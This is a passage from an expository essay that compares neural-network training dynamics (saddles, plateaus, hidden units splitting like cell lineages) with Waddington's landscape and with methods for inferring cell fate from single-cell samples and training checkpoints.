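If both modes start at 10⁻¹² instead, they reach half strength at about 4.8 and 13.8. The waits roughly double, but each drop takes as long as before. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes more generally how the wait near each saddle grows with the logarithm of the inverse starting size, while the time to move to the next saddle does not. With a starting strength of 0.1, the half-strength times are about 0.6 and 1.1, and the plateaus disappear.

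### Narrow networks inside wide ones

A linear network with one hidden unit can learn only one mode. Its loss is lowest, at 0.5, when it learns the stronger mode. The two-unit network therefore pauses at the best solution of a one-unit network.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) prove that any rest point of a narrow network gives rise to rest points of a wider one. Their proof covers many architectures, and a unit can be a hidden neuron, an attention head or a convolutional kernel (a small filter that a network slides across an image). The simplest way to widen the network is to add a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. The gradient of its outgoing weights is zero because its activity is zero, and the gradient of its incoming weights is zero because its outgoing weights are zero.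 The new unit's weights therefore stay at zero, and the other units stay at rest because the new unit doesn't affect them. These rest points are saddles in linear networks that still have modes to learn, and under mild conditions they are saddles in other architectures too.

Zhang and colleagues also identify routes between the saddles along invariant manifolds, which are sets of weights that gradient flow never leaves if it starts there. For example, a silent unit stays silent, and two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical. On such a manifold, a wide network behaves like a narrower one. In the example with two modes, the invariant manifold where the second unit is silent contains the saddle at zero, the saddle at (3, 0) and the path between them. The run in the table starts slightly off this manifold but stays close to it until the second mode has grown.

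### Why one part pulls ahead

Training follows these routes only if one part of the network grows much faster than the rest. Zhang and colleagues find two possible causes.

The first is the data. In a linear network with small weights, all the hidden units grow fastest along the mode with the largest singular value. When that mode is strong, the others are still tiny, as in the table.

The second is the starting weights. Some units contain a product of their own weights, so their growth accelerates as they get larger. This happens in linear self-attention, an attention layer without the usual softmax function. The simplest equation for this kind of growth is dv/dt = v². Suppose two units follow it from 0.001 and 0.0008. When the first reaches 1, at a time of 999, the second has reached only about 0.004. The first unit started 25% larger and is now about 250 times as large. Under exponential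 growth at equal rates, it would still be 25% larger.

The two causes have different consequences, which Zhang and colleagues tested in simulations of a linear network and of linear self-attention.

| | Separation caused by the data | Separation caused by the starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| What pulls ahead | One direction, in all units together | One unit |
| Weights during a plateau | Low rank: all units combine a few directions | Sparse: a few large units, the rest near zero |
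| Result of adding units | Almost no change | Shorter plateaus |
| Result of equal singular values | Only the first plateau remains | Plateaus shorten but remain |

More units shorten the plateaus in self-attention because the largest starting values then lie closer together, so the next unit is less far behind.

They also predicted that a network need not start near a saddle to reach a plateau. They gave a linear network large weights of low rank and added a small disturbance. The loss fell quickly at first and then reached a plateau, which they believe nobody had seen before. The two-mode network does the same if the first mode starts at 1.5 and the second at 10⁻⁶. Its loss falls at once from about 1.6 to 0.5, then stays there until the second mode grows. These tests support the theory well because they vary its proposed causes separately and the plateaus change as predicted.

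Networks with large random starting weights generally begin far from the invariant manifolds and don't show saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Networks of tanh units, whose response flattens for large inputs, probably don't either, even with small starting weights. Zhang and colleagues analyse the dynamics only for two-layer networks and rely on simulations for deeper ones. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs for linear networks and for some two-layer nonlinear networks with particular training data, but describes the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

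Corlouer and colleagues modelled SGD in deep linear networks and found that batch noise changes how long each transition takes but not the order in which the modes appear. The noise along a mode peaks before the network has fully learned that mode. Their equations assume that the weights of different layers are already aligned and balanced, as in the example with u = v, but they saw the same broad pattern in experiments without this assumption.

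### A sequence on a fixed surface

A saddle in training is easy to confuse with a bifurcation because a small push has a large effect at both. When u = v, the equation for the weights becomes

du/dt = su − u³

This is the earlier equation for a dividing valley, with s in place of the control parameter μ. Signals can raise μ while a cell rests in the valley, but the data fix s before training begins, so the ridge is already there and the weights start almost on top of it. Passing a saddle moves the weights but doesn't change the surface's rest points or the routes between them.

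The language of bifurcation can still be useful for describing part of a network. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a small attention model whose weights start near zero. In the first stage, the attention weights hardly grow, because the term that drives their growth vanishes at the starting saddle, while other weights grow quickly. Viewed alone, the attention weights might seem to be in a resting state that later becomes unstable, with the other weights acting as the control parameter. The full loss surface stays fixed, however, and the weights only move to a different place on it.

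Training paths fork near the saddle at zero. There, the sum u + v of the first mode's weights grows exponentially while the difference u − v shrinks. If the sum starts positive, both weights end near √3, and if it starts negative, both end near −√3. The line u + v = 0 is the separatrix between these outcomes. The product uv is 3 either way. The second mode forks the same way, so the network has four such endpoints, and all of them compute the same function.

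The network passes the saddles in sequence as it learns no modes, then one, then two, and with enough training it always reaches the end. The order in which it learns the modes doesn't change where it finishes. If the second mode starts above about 0.007 while the first starts at 10⁻⁶, the second reaches half strength first, and the network can pause near (0, 1) instead of (3, 0), but it still finishes at (3, 1).

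This resembles the maturation of a single cell type more than a decision between two. In Waddington's drawing, each saddle would be a nearly level stretch of one valley. The parts of a network may behave differently, since *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory* (2025) describes a branching tree of transitions among a network's memories.

### Polygons in a toy model

Training a nonlinear network can stop at solutions that compute different functions. The toy model of superposition (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) is small enough to show this. It compresses several inputs into fewer hidden values and is trained to reconstruct them. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a version with six inputs and two hidden values, where only one input is active at a time, with a strength between 0 and 1.

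The network represents each input by an arrow in a plane. To reconstruct an input, it measures how far the hidden values extend along that input's arrow, adds an adjustable number called a bias, and replaces negative results with zero. Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for the loss and identified 18 families of rest points. In the basic forms, some arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon and the others have zero length.

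With a pentagon, the network can reconstruct five inputs, but it always outputs the same value for the sixth. The loss is 0.069 if that value is zero and 0.062 if it is 1/12. A hexagon represents all six inputs and has a loss of 0.048.

Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples, starting each one near a square to make transitions easy to see. Seven of the 30 runs they report, each with a different random seed, passed from one known form to another. In one typical run, the loss first levelled off at a square with one dead corner, whose output was always zero. It then dropped to a plateau with all four corners working, and later to one with a pentagon. In a second experiment, 400 runs with more varied starting points also spent most of their time on plateaus where the loss matched that of a known form.

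These results are good evidence that rest points organize learning in this model, but the plateaus are not all saddles. The loss formula has kinks at the squares, so its curvature there depends on the direction of approach. The pentagons are local minima with flat floors. When the sixth arrow has zero length, its bias can take any negative value without changing the loss. If the bias rises above zero, the loss begins to fall from 0.069 to 0.062. A network can therefore leave this plateau over the edge of the flat floor without crossing a saddle.

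No SGD run turned a pentagon into a hexagon, though Chen and colleagues suggest that this may happen rarely. A Bayesian learner, which does not have to move step by step across the surface, switched to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples, close to the theoretical prediction of 601. The networks trained by SGD had more examples than that, so a better solution existed on the same surface, but the runs that got to a pentagon did not reach it.

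The pentagons also provide a fork in the computed function. The loss treats all six inputs alike, so it is the same whichever input a pentagon leaves out. But a network that leaves out the sixth input and one that leaves out the third produce different outputs whenever either input is active. The inputs have fixed meanings outside the network, so switching which one is left out changes more than labels, whereas reordering the hidden units does not. Rotating the whole polygon changes the weights but not the function.

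### When branches compute different functions

Competition for limited room might explain why some forks matter, since a network that can't represent everything has to leave something out. But competition is not enough by itself. Consider the one-unit linear network again, and suppose it has learned the weaker mode. Its loss is 4.5, against 0.5 for the stronger one. Let the unit turn gradually from the weaker direction towards the stronger, with θ as the angle that remains. With the best strength at each angle, the loss is

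½(10 − (1 + 2cos²θ)²)

The loss falls steadily from the weaker mode at θ = 90° to the stronger mode at θ = 0. The weaker mode is therefore a saddle, and almost any disturbance eventually leads the network to the stronger one. A fork leads to lasting differences only if each competing solution is stable, as the pentagons are.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) applies the idea of competition to language models. It argues that small models lack room for every capability, so their random starting weights and the order of the training data determine which ones they acquire. Performance on a task should then form separate clusters across runs instead of spreading around an average. To avoid training many large models from scratch, the researchers took models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, reset the upper layer to random values, and continued training on mixtures of news text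 and multiple-choice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. Clusters would be consistent with a fork, but they could also arise if some runs were slower than others.

The same doubt applies to Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), who had saved checkpoints to work with. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examined Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million weights, using ten training runs for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits. Some runs of the smaller models still failed this task at the last checkpoint, after 143,000 steps. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million weights and at 410 million, though at different times, and larger models succeeded earlier on average.

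The differences in timing among the larger models look like maturation, because every run eventually succeeds. The smaller models' failures are harder to interpret. Those runs may have reached a different fate, or they may have stopped too early. Longer training would help distinguish these possibilities, just as waiting helps show whether a cell is becoming a different type or is only delayed.

Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on an artificial task with 16 output bits. Each output depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The total loss fell in jumps, each corresponding to learning the rule for one output. Networks with different random seeds learned the rules in different orders. This is the nonlinear counterpart of reversing the two modes above, since the networks pass through different intermediate solutions but have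 only one complete solution to learn.

The networks that learned either to count parentheses or to check their nesting are better evidence for a functional fork, because switching from one rule to the other wouldn't lower the training loss. The experiments don't show whether the runs separate at a saddle.

### What a plateau in a larger model can mean

The shape of a loss curve does contain some information about the surface. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate |∇L|², the squared length of the gradient. That rate itself changes at

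−2 ∇Lᵀ H ∇L

where H is again the Hessian. The descent can therefore speed up only where the surface curves downwards in the direction of travel. In a bowl, however uneven its walls, the loss may level off but never falls faster again later. A plateau followed by an accelerating drop rules out a simple bowl, at least for very small steps without noise.

A long plateau followed by a sudden drop can occur without a saddle. A surface with the height −eˣ slopes downwards everywhere and has no rest point, yet the height of a system released at x = −10 would show this pattern. The system needs about 22,000 units of time to reach x = 0, but it covers the last unit of distance in only 1.7.

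Plateaus in ordinary training can have other causes, such as the bouncing at a high learning rate in the river valley described earlier. An apparent plateau can also come from the graph's time axis. A loss that decays at a steady exponential rate has no initial plateau on a linear axis but appears to have one on a logarithmic axis.

The most direct evidence for saddle-like stages in transformers comes from artificial languages. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025), each token depends on a fixed number of earlier tokens, and the model has to infer the probabilities from its input. During training, the loss levelled off at the values that simpler predictors achieve by using fewer earlier tokens. The paper also constructs weights for these predictors and shows that they satisfy a condition for the gradient to vanish or nearly vanish. These results connect each plateau to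 a particular simpler function and a known place on the loss surface. Work on small attention models with tiny starting weights, such as *Focus and Dilution*, gives a matching account of how training might escape from such places.

Other studies identify what causes a plateau but not the shape of the loss landscape there. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) studied transformers on algorithmic tasks. During the plateau, the models tended to repeat tokens, and their internal representations became too similar to one another. They stayed there because they learned the attention pattern slowly, but the study doesn't explain why. When Baherwani and colleagues biased a transformer towards the correct attention pattern in the 16-bit task, it learned smoothly and almost at once. In the Pythia models, they copied the attention patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effect from the first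 successful checkpoint into the one before it, and recovered most of the missing performance. These experiments are strong evidence that attention is the bottleneck. The bottleneck could come from a saddle or from a broad, gently sloping region where the useful pattern barely affects the gradient.

The total loss of a large language model usually falls smoothly, while particular capabilities appear abruptly. This can happen if the model learns many things at different times, because the many small drops add up to a smooth curve. But that weakens the claim that the whole network moves from saddle to saddle. If some capability is always in the middle of a rapid change, the full gradient is never close to zero, so the network is never near a saddle. The stages then belong to separate capabilities rather than to the whole network. Hoogland and colleagues' stages also don't prove that the transformer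 passed a saddle at each boundary.

An engineer could test for a saddle more directly by measuring the gradient and curvature at checkpoints saved during a plateau. A small gradient and a direction of downward curvature would support the saddle explanation. The engineer could also repeat the run with smaller starting weights. In the two-mode network, squaring the starting strength roughly doubles the wait before each drop, while a plateau caused by bouncing at a high learning rate should depend much more on the learning rate than on the starting weights.

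## Hidden units that split like cell lineages

A closer comparison with an embryo requires many balls that start alike and become different within one system. Boukacem, Leary and colleagues treat each hidden unit as such a ball in *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks*.

### Units that a researcher can look at

Their network classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images of 28 × 28 pixels. Each hidden unit has 784 weights, one for each pixel, so a researcher can display the weights as an image. The team calls this set of weights a memory. The network's score for the digit d is

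score_d = tanh( Σ l_d F(M·x/T) )

where x is the image, M is a memory, M·x measures how well the two match, and the sum runs over all the memories. F raises a positive number to the power n and replaces a negative one with zero. Each memory also has ten labels l_d, between −1 and 1, which make it count for or against each digit. Gradient descent adjusts both the memories and the labels.

The exponent n controls how far the best match outweighs the others. If one memory matches an image at 0.9 and another at 0.8, the first contributes 1.4 times as much as the second with n = 3, but 34 times as much with n = 30. The temperature T, which is unrelated to noise here, divides every match. Changing it alters how strongly the memories affect the score but not the ratio between their contributions. The team reports it as T_r = T/784, which is 1 when T equals the match between a purely black-and-white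 image and itself.

In its main experiments, the team trained 100 memories on 200 images, 20 of each digit. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training images to a memory, so the team could calculate how much each image had contributed. With n = 3, a trained memory was a disordered blend of many images, with small positive and negative contributions from different digits. With high n and high temperature, it looked like one training image or a few images of the same digit. The team calls such a memory a prototype.

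### Spreading out or splitting

The path to these end states also depended on n. In a run with n = 3 and T_r = 0.85, the memories spread towards almost all the digits at the same time. At first the network recognized only 1s, and around epoch 370 it began to recognize some examples of nearly every digit.

With n = 30 and the same temperature, the memories separated in steps.

| Stage of training | What the memories looked like |
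|---|---|
| Start | Nearly identical, and soon all like a 1 |
| Epoch 900 | All like a mixture of digits, typically 1 and 9 |
| Epoch 1,250 | One group like a 1 again, another like a mixture of 4, 7 and 9 |
| Until epoch 1,800 | Future 3s and future 5s still identical |
| Last epochs | Memories of the same digit turning into different examples of it |

The network typically learned 1, 4 and 9 first, then 7, then 5 and 6, then 3 and 8, and finally 0 and 2. The order varied somewhat with the starting weights and other settings, but it became more reproducible as n increased. Digits that look alike tended to appear together, which suggests that the images determine much of the order.

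A UMAP plot of the memories looked like a branching tree, and the branching also appeared without UMAP. In a run with only 1s, 4s and 7s, the team measured how much each digit contributed to each memory. The memories first split where the 1s contributed about half, and one of the resulting groups split again where the 4s and 7s each contributed about half. With n = 3, the memories split only once, and their paths after the split were scattered.

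Memories that ended as the same digit followed nearly the same path, which Boukacem and colleagues call canalization. The memories converge on the same mixtures, which is some evidence of canalization in Waddington's sense, but pushing one memory off its path would test it more directly.

### Why nearly identical units separate

A model with two units and two data points shows how a split can happen. The data points sit at −1 and 1 on a line, and each unit is a point that can move along it. Each data point pulls both units towards it, dividing its pull in proportion to exp(−β × distance²/2), so the nearer unit gets the larger share. The number β acts like n, since a high value gives almost all the pull to the nearer unit.

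While the two units are in the same place, they get equal shares and move together to the midpoint, 0. Now suppose that they are slightly apart, at z and −z. In a suitable unit of time, gradient descent with very small steps gives

dz/dt = tanh(βz) − z

For small z, the right-hand side is about (β − 1)z. With β = 0.5, the gap closes and the units stay at the midpoint. With β = 2, the gap grows until the units settle near 0.96 and −0.96. The midpoint is then a saddle, which attracts the units while they are together and repels them once they differ.

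Lateral inhibition between two identical cells is the closest biological counterpart of this split, because swapping the cells, like swapping the units, only reverses the sign of z. This symmetry is exact for hidden units but only approximate in real tissue. *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (2025) explains that common training methods, including SGD and Adam, treat the units of a layer interchangeably. Only differences in the units' weights, from random initialization or noise, can separate them.

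The slope under one unit also depends on the other unit's position. With β = 2, a unit at the midpoint moves towards 1 if the other is near −1, and towards −1 if the other is near 1.

### Bifurcations between one set-up and the next

Boukacem and colleagues analysed a single split in a network with two memories and two digits, such as 1 and 4. Before the split, both memories are the same mixture of the two digits, described by the first digit's contribution, α, and the first digit's label, ℓ. The second digit's label is −ℓ. The mixtures at which α and ℓ stop changing attract the memories while the memories are identical, but become saddles once the memories can differ.

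The number of these attracting mixtures depends on n. At n = 20 there are two, each mostly one digit with some of the other, and both have weak labels. By about n = 30, a saddle-node bifurcation has left only one, an even mixture with a label near zero. At higher n, another saddle-node bifurcation brings the number back to two. Each now has slightly more of one digit and a clear label, and both become purer as n rises further. The first change is close to a pitchfork bifurcation because the two images have nearly but not exactly equal overall strength.

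The researchers choose n before training and keep it fixed during each run. These bifurcations therefore come from changing n between runs, much as a mutation can give one embryo a different landscape from another. Within a run, the saddles stay in place and the memories move past them.

If the control parameter β instead rose slowly from 0.5 to 2 during training, the units in the two-unit model would stay at the midpoint until β passed 1 and then separate. This would be a pitchfork bifurcation, like a cell's valley dividing as a signal grows stronger.

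Bifurcations do occur during training if the ball instead stands for the network's activity and the weights shape the ground beneath it. Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025), in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, studied a network of 81 neurons whose connections change with the neurons' activity. They froze the weights at different stages of learning and examined how the activity settled when the network recalled a pattern. As the weights changed, attractors for individual patterns appeared and disappeared through bifurcations.

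### How the first saddle affects the final mix

Boukacem and colleagues next trained 100 memories on 1s, 7s and 9s, starting them all near a 1 in some runs and near a 7 in others. At a temperature near 1, with low or high n, the two starts usually led to different first saddles, and runs then ended with a high proportion of the digit they had started near. With intermediate n, both starts led to the same mixed saddle, and the final memories were more evenly balanced.

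The starting point alone doesn't explain this result, since it stops mattering when both starts lead to the same saddle. Reordering the hidden units can't turn a network with mostly 1s into one with mostly 7s, so these two outcomes are closer to having different fates than are reordered copies of one network separated by ridges.

Temperature determined how far the splitting went. With n = 25, all ten digits had memories up to a T_r of about 0.85. As the temperature rose further, digits disappeared in roughly the reverse of the order the network normally learns them: first 0 and 2, then 3 and 8, then 5 and 6, then 4, 7 and 9. Above T_r = 1, only 1s remained. The team concludes that the memories were stuck at saddles near the root of the tree, and compares them with progenitor cells that biologists keep from maturing by supplying the right signals.

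The reversed order is good evidence for this account, but memories described as "stuck at a saddle" may be leaving it very slowly, or the mixture may have become a true attractor, as the midpoint does in the two-unit model when β falls below 1. Longer training would help to distinguish these cases. The comparison with progenitor cells fits better if the mixture is an attractor, because those cells can stay immature indefinitely.

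### Growing the tree by duplication

Robin Thériault, a member of the same team, and Daniele Tantari found a similar tree in a related network. In *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory*, each memory's share of an image depends on exp(β × match), so β again controls how selective the memories are. They duplicate some of a trained network's hidden units, then halve the weights that link each original and its copy to the digits (the class weights). This puts the wider network at a rest point, which they prove is a saddle if β is large enough.

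The required β depends on how much the images assigned to a unit differ. If a unit represents only one image, its two copies have no images to divide between them, and the proof does not show a way for them to separate. The same rule holds in the two-unit model, where the midpoint is a saddle when β times the variance of the data (here 1) is greater than 1.

Thériault and Tantari used this result to speed up training. They trained a few units, duplicated them, pushed each pair of copies apart in the direction that lowered the loss fastest, and repeated. Training time grew roughly with the logarithm of the final number of units, rather than in proportion to that number as in ordinary training. Accuracy on MNIST was about the same. The speed-up is evidence that duplicated units can leave these saddles quickly. The method also resembles a cell lineage more closely than Boukacem and colleagues'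 experiment does, because an embryo gains cells by division, while their 100 memories all exist from the start.

In a network of 1,000 memories with a high, fixed β, many memories stayed noisy and contributed nothing to classification. Accuracy was 96% when SGD adjusted β along with the weights and a modified loss kept β from rising too quickly, compared with 91% for the best fixed β reported. If we consider only the memories, the trained β acts as a control parameter that changes during training, but it is another coordinate on the full loss surface.

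### How far the units resemble cells

The memories resemble the cells of an embryo in several ways that a whole network can't. They have a common origin, pass through shared intermediate states and end in different roles within one system. The set of roles can also be more predictable than the role of any single unit. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) notes that separate runs often learn essentially the same features in a layer, while the starting weights decide which unit takes which feature. In an embryo, a cell's role usually depends much more on its position and the signals it receives.

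The comparison is weaker for the surface, which shifts under each memory as the other memories change. Boukacem and colleagues compare this shifting to the ropes in Waddington's second drawing, and suggest that the labels might correspond to slower properties of a cell, such as the chemical marks on its DNA packaging. But gradient descent adjusts the labels too. The 100 memories and their labels are the 79,400 coordinates of one point moving over a fixed loss surface. The tree shows that point's single path as 100 separate ones, so a branch of the tree isn't a valley of the loss landscape.

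Both studies also used small networks and simple images, and the same researcher worked on both. The tree was clearest in a regime far from that of most ordinary networks. At n = 1, F is the same as the common ReLU unit, but the memories no longer split in sequence even at n = 3.

### Neurons and attention heads

*Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) reports tree-shaped learning curves in Gaussian mixtures, the family that includes the two-unit model, and in restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn to reproduce the statistics of their data. *Modeling Structured Data Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines in the Teacher-Student Setting* (2024) describes three phases for a machine with two hidden units that learns two related patterns. In one phase the units are identical, in another they differ but are equally close to both patterns, and in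 the third each unit matches a different pattern. Like the regimes of n, these phases occur under different learning conditions rather than at successive moments of one run.

In *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence from an ordinary layered network. They trained a network from very small weights and recorded when the distance between pairs of neurons passed a threshold. These moments coincided with the fastest drops in loss. However, the neurons started close together only because all the weights were tiny, so neurons in a network with ordinary starting weights would not start from a shared progenitor state.

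Ziyin and colleagues also argue that a penalty on large weights can make similar neurons identical again, so branches of the tree could rejoin, whereas Waddington's valleys only divide. The researchers found similar degrees of symmetry in the attention layers of two vision transformers of different sizes, but this result describes finished models and doesn't show how the layers' parts became different.

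It is still unclear whether attention heads split from a common state. Attention is a promising place to look because its softmax function uses exponentials and can be as selective as a high n. Heads start with different random weights, so an engineer would need to compare their behavior at successive checkpoints, such as which earlier tokens they attend to. If groups of heads behaved alike for a long time and then separated in a similar order across runs, that would be good evidence of a lineage.

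## Reconstructing paths from cell samples and from checkpoints

An engineer can follow a network from one checkpoint to the next because saving its weights doesn't change the network. Biologists can rarely follow a cell this way. To read a cell's RNA, they usually break the cell open, copy the RNA into DNA and sequence the DNA. This shows how active thousands of genes were at one moment, but it destroys the cell, so nobody can see what it would have become. Biologists therefore sample many cells at different stages and infer the path of one cell from the others.

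### One sample, several possible histories

Let n be the number of cells at each value of x, where x describes gene activity. With a single gene, n changes at the rate

∂n/∂t = −∂(Fn)/∂x + ε ∂²n/∂x² + gn

The first term is drift, the average movement of cells at speed F. The second is diffusion, in which noise of strength ε spreads the cells out. In the last term, g is the rate of division minus the rate of death. A sequencing experiment estimates n, but F, ε and g are unknown.

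Even perfect data on the cell density n do not determine how cells move, as Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots*. Suppose that cells are spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1 and that their numbers are steady. If cells in the left half divide at a net rate of 0.1 per hour and cells in the right half die at the same rate, the equation implies that cells drift to the right, fastest in the middle at 0.05 per hour. If cells die on the left and divide on the right, they must drift to the left instead. A sample looks the same in both cases. Migration into or out of the tissue has the same effect as division and death.

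The strength of the noise is just as hard to infer. A bell-shaped density with a variance of 1 can come from F = −x with ε = 1, or from F = −0.01x with ε = 0.01. The influence of a cell's starting position fades in about 1 unit of time in the first case and about 100 in the second. Rotation can't be detected from the density either, as in the rotating system described earlier. Some cells may also be moving right and others left because of a property that RNA sequencing does not record, such as their location in the tissue.

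To get a single answer, Weinreb and colleagues assume that a cell's RNA contains everything relevant to its future and that the dynamics have no rotation, so a potential exists. Their method, population balance analysis, uses the researcher's estimates of growth and noise. It links each sampled cell to the cells most like it and calculates how likely a cell is to move between their states.

In a test on 200 simulated cells with two possible fates, the method's predictions of fate and timing had correlations of about 0.96 with the true values when it used the correct growth and noise. When the estimates of growth and noise were wrong by as much as a factor of five, the correlation stayed above 0.93 for timing but fell towards 0.77 for fate. In a simulated gene circuit that oscillated before committing to a fate, the method could not predict which fate the uncommitted cells favoured.

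The team also applied the method to 3,803 blood progenitors from mice and compared its predictions with older experiments on 12 groups of progenitors. The correlation was 0.91 after they left out one group, for which more recent studies support the prediction over the older result. The agreement is close, especially since few gene networks have an exact potential. But the comparison used the average fate of each group, and a method that predicts averages well can still predict individual cells badly.

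### Order, direction and ancestry

Trajectory ordering places cells along a line or a branching tree according to how similar they are. Each cell gets a number, called its pseudotime, that represents its progress. If three cells have activities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the method can put them in that order, but the researcher has to decide which end is the start. Pseudotime is not measured in hours, and a crowded part of the line may be a slow stage or one in which cells divide often.

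Some methods instead treat development as a random walk among the sampled cells. In their review of single-cell methods, Zhang and colleagues point out that if the steps depend only on similarity, the walk at steady state moves between any two cells equally often in each direction. Such a method therefore finds no net probability flux, regardless of how the real cells behave.

RNA velocity uses the fact that a cell makes RNA in an unfinished form and then cuts out some pieces, a step called splicing. If u is the amount of unspliced RNA from a gene and s the amount of spliced RNA, a simple model gives

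ds/dt = βu − γs

where β is the rate of splicing and γ the rate of decay. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5 per hour, a cell with u = 10 and s = 20 is in balance. If u is 15 instead, s is rising by 5 molecules per hour, so the gene has probably become more active recently. Doing this for many genes gives each cell an arrow, which could in principle reveal a rotation.

However, the arrows depend on the model of noise. Genes often make RNA in short bursts. Just after a burst, u is high and the arrow points upwards, even if the gene's average activity is constant. *Studying stochastic systems biology of the cell with single-cell genomics data* expresses reservations about RNA velocity for this reason, since the usual versions assume simpler noise. It also raises the more basic problem that researchers have no clear account of how one sample comes to contain both early and late stages.

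Optimal transport pairs cells from earlier and later samples so that the total change is as small as possible. Suppose both samples have one cell at −1 and another at 1. In the pairing with the least change, neither cell moves, although the cells may actually have swapped places. A third sample taken halfway through could reveal the swap.

Growth can also cause errors in this method. Suppose a dish holds 50 cells of type A and 50 of type B, and later 80% of the cells are type A. Without a correction for growth, optimal transport gives a result in which 60% of the B cells became A cells. But if each A cell divided twice and the B cells did not divide, there would be 200 A cells and 50 B cells, which is also 80% type A. Counting the cells would distinguish between these explanations, but sequencing a sample gives only the proportions.

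Schiebinger and colleagues (2019) applied optimal transport, with estimates of growth included, to mouse cells being reprogrammed into stem cells. They sequenced about 315,000 cells, sampled every half day for 18 days. They checked whether the method could reconstruct a sample they had held back. This tests the predicted mixture of cells at that time, but not whether the method matched individual cells to their true ancestors.

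| Method | Data | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory ordering | One sample | Similar cells are at similar stages | An order with branches, but no clock time |
| RNA velocity | One sample, with spliced and unspliced RNA counted separately | A simple model of splicing and decay | Direction of change over the next few hours |
| Optimal transport | Samples from several times and estimates of growth | Cells change as little as possible between samples | Probable ancestors and descendants |

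More recent methods fit the population equation itself. *scPD* describes software that builds on earlier work by Fischer and colleagues and estimates drift, diffusion and net growth together. *Towards a mathematical theory of trajectory inference* (Lavenant, 2021) proves that for one class of noisy processes, samples from a series of times are enough to recover the true paths. That class cannot include every rotating system, because once a system reaches its steady state, all its samples look alike however often a biologist takes them.

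### Barcodes and sister cells

A genetic barcode is a stretch of DNA that a cell passes on to its descendants, so cells with the same barcode belong to one family. *Decoding cell fate* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes barcodes that stay fixed from barcodes that a gene-editing enzyme keeps changing as cells divide. Fixed barcodes identify the family but reveal little about the order in which its members separated. Changing barcodes record more of that order, but they can produce a false family tree if unrelated cells acquire the same change or sequencing misses a barcode. Sequencing a barcode still destroys the cell, although live-cell sequencing may eventually allow repeated measurements.

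Biologists can get around part of this problem by sequencing some cells of a family early and others after they have matured. The early cell then shows roughly what its sisters were like before they matured. In *Lineage tracing on transcriptional landscapes links state to fate during differentiation*, Weinreb, Rodriguez-Fraticelli and colleagues (2020) did this with blood-forming cells from mice and used machine learning to test how well gene activity predicts fate. It predicted fate only partly, because the cells had biases towards particular fates that RNA sequencing did not detect. Methods based on single samples also placed the choice of fate later than it happened.

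Comparing sister cells can reveal a bias in cell fate that RNA measurements miss. Suppose that cells with the same RNA become either of two blood types equally often, so that RNA predicts their fate no better than a coin toss. If chance alone decides each cell's fate, two sisters grown apart will match half the time. If instead each family has a hidden bias that sends 90% of its cells to one of the two types, sisters will match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time.

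These hidden biases are a serious problem for any landscape whose axes are all gene activities. Two cells at the same point can have different futures even without noise, because the landscape omits a variable that affects what they become.

Barcodes also let researchers compare whole embryos. *Comprehensive Lineage Tracing Maps the Landscape of Cell Fate Decisions* reports family trees for more than 1.4 million cells from 16 mouse embryos, which resolve about 75% of the cell divisions. The trees were very similar across embryos. This is good evidence that the overall order of branching is typical of mouse development, though a tree does not record the ancestors' gene activity.

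### What happens between checkpoints

Successive checkpoints record every weight of the same network, so there is no need to match a checkpoint with its ancestor. They still leave gaps in the path, which reach 1,000 training steps in the Pythia language models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes the schedule of 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

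Each step uses about 2.1 million tokens, so the model trains on about 2.1 billion tokens between later checkpoints. Earlier work cited by van der Wal and colleagues found that the attention heads behind the induction circuit form at about 2.5 billion tokens. For Pythia, that would be near step 1,200, between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000. An engineer could use these checkpoints to compare the model before and after the heads form, but not to observe them forming.

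Saving checkpoints at regular intervals can also hide fast movement. If a weight jumps from one valley wall to the other at every step, as in the steep valleys described earlier, it will be on the same wall in every checkpoint saved at a multiple of 1,000 steps, and will appear to be still.

Engineers can often fill a gap between two checkpoints by restarting from the earlier one and saving more frequently. To do this, they need the weights, the optimiser's velocities or running averages, and the order of the batches. Even then, small rounding differences may cause the repeated run to drift from the original.

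The checkpoint schedule can also affect measurements of change. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how much the models' internal representations of grammar and meaning changed between consecutive checkpoints. The change grew until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000 and then declined. But the intervals between checkpoints also grow during the first 1,000 steps, so a model changing at a constant rate could show some of the same early rise. One way to check would be to divide each change by the number of steps between the two checkpoints.

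### Whether one run is typical

Researchers can compare complete training runs only if someone has trained the same model more than once. Van der Wal and colleagues provide ten runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Each run has its own random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and which examples go into each batch. An earlier collection, MultiBERTs, contains 25 finished models but intermediate checkpoints for only five.

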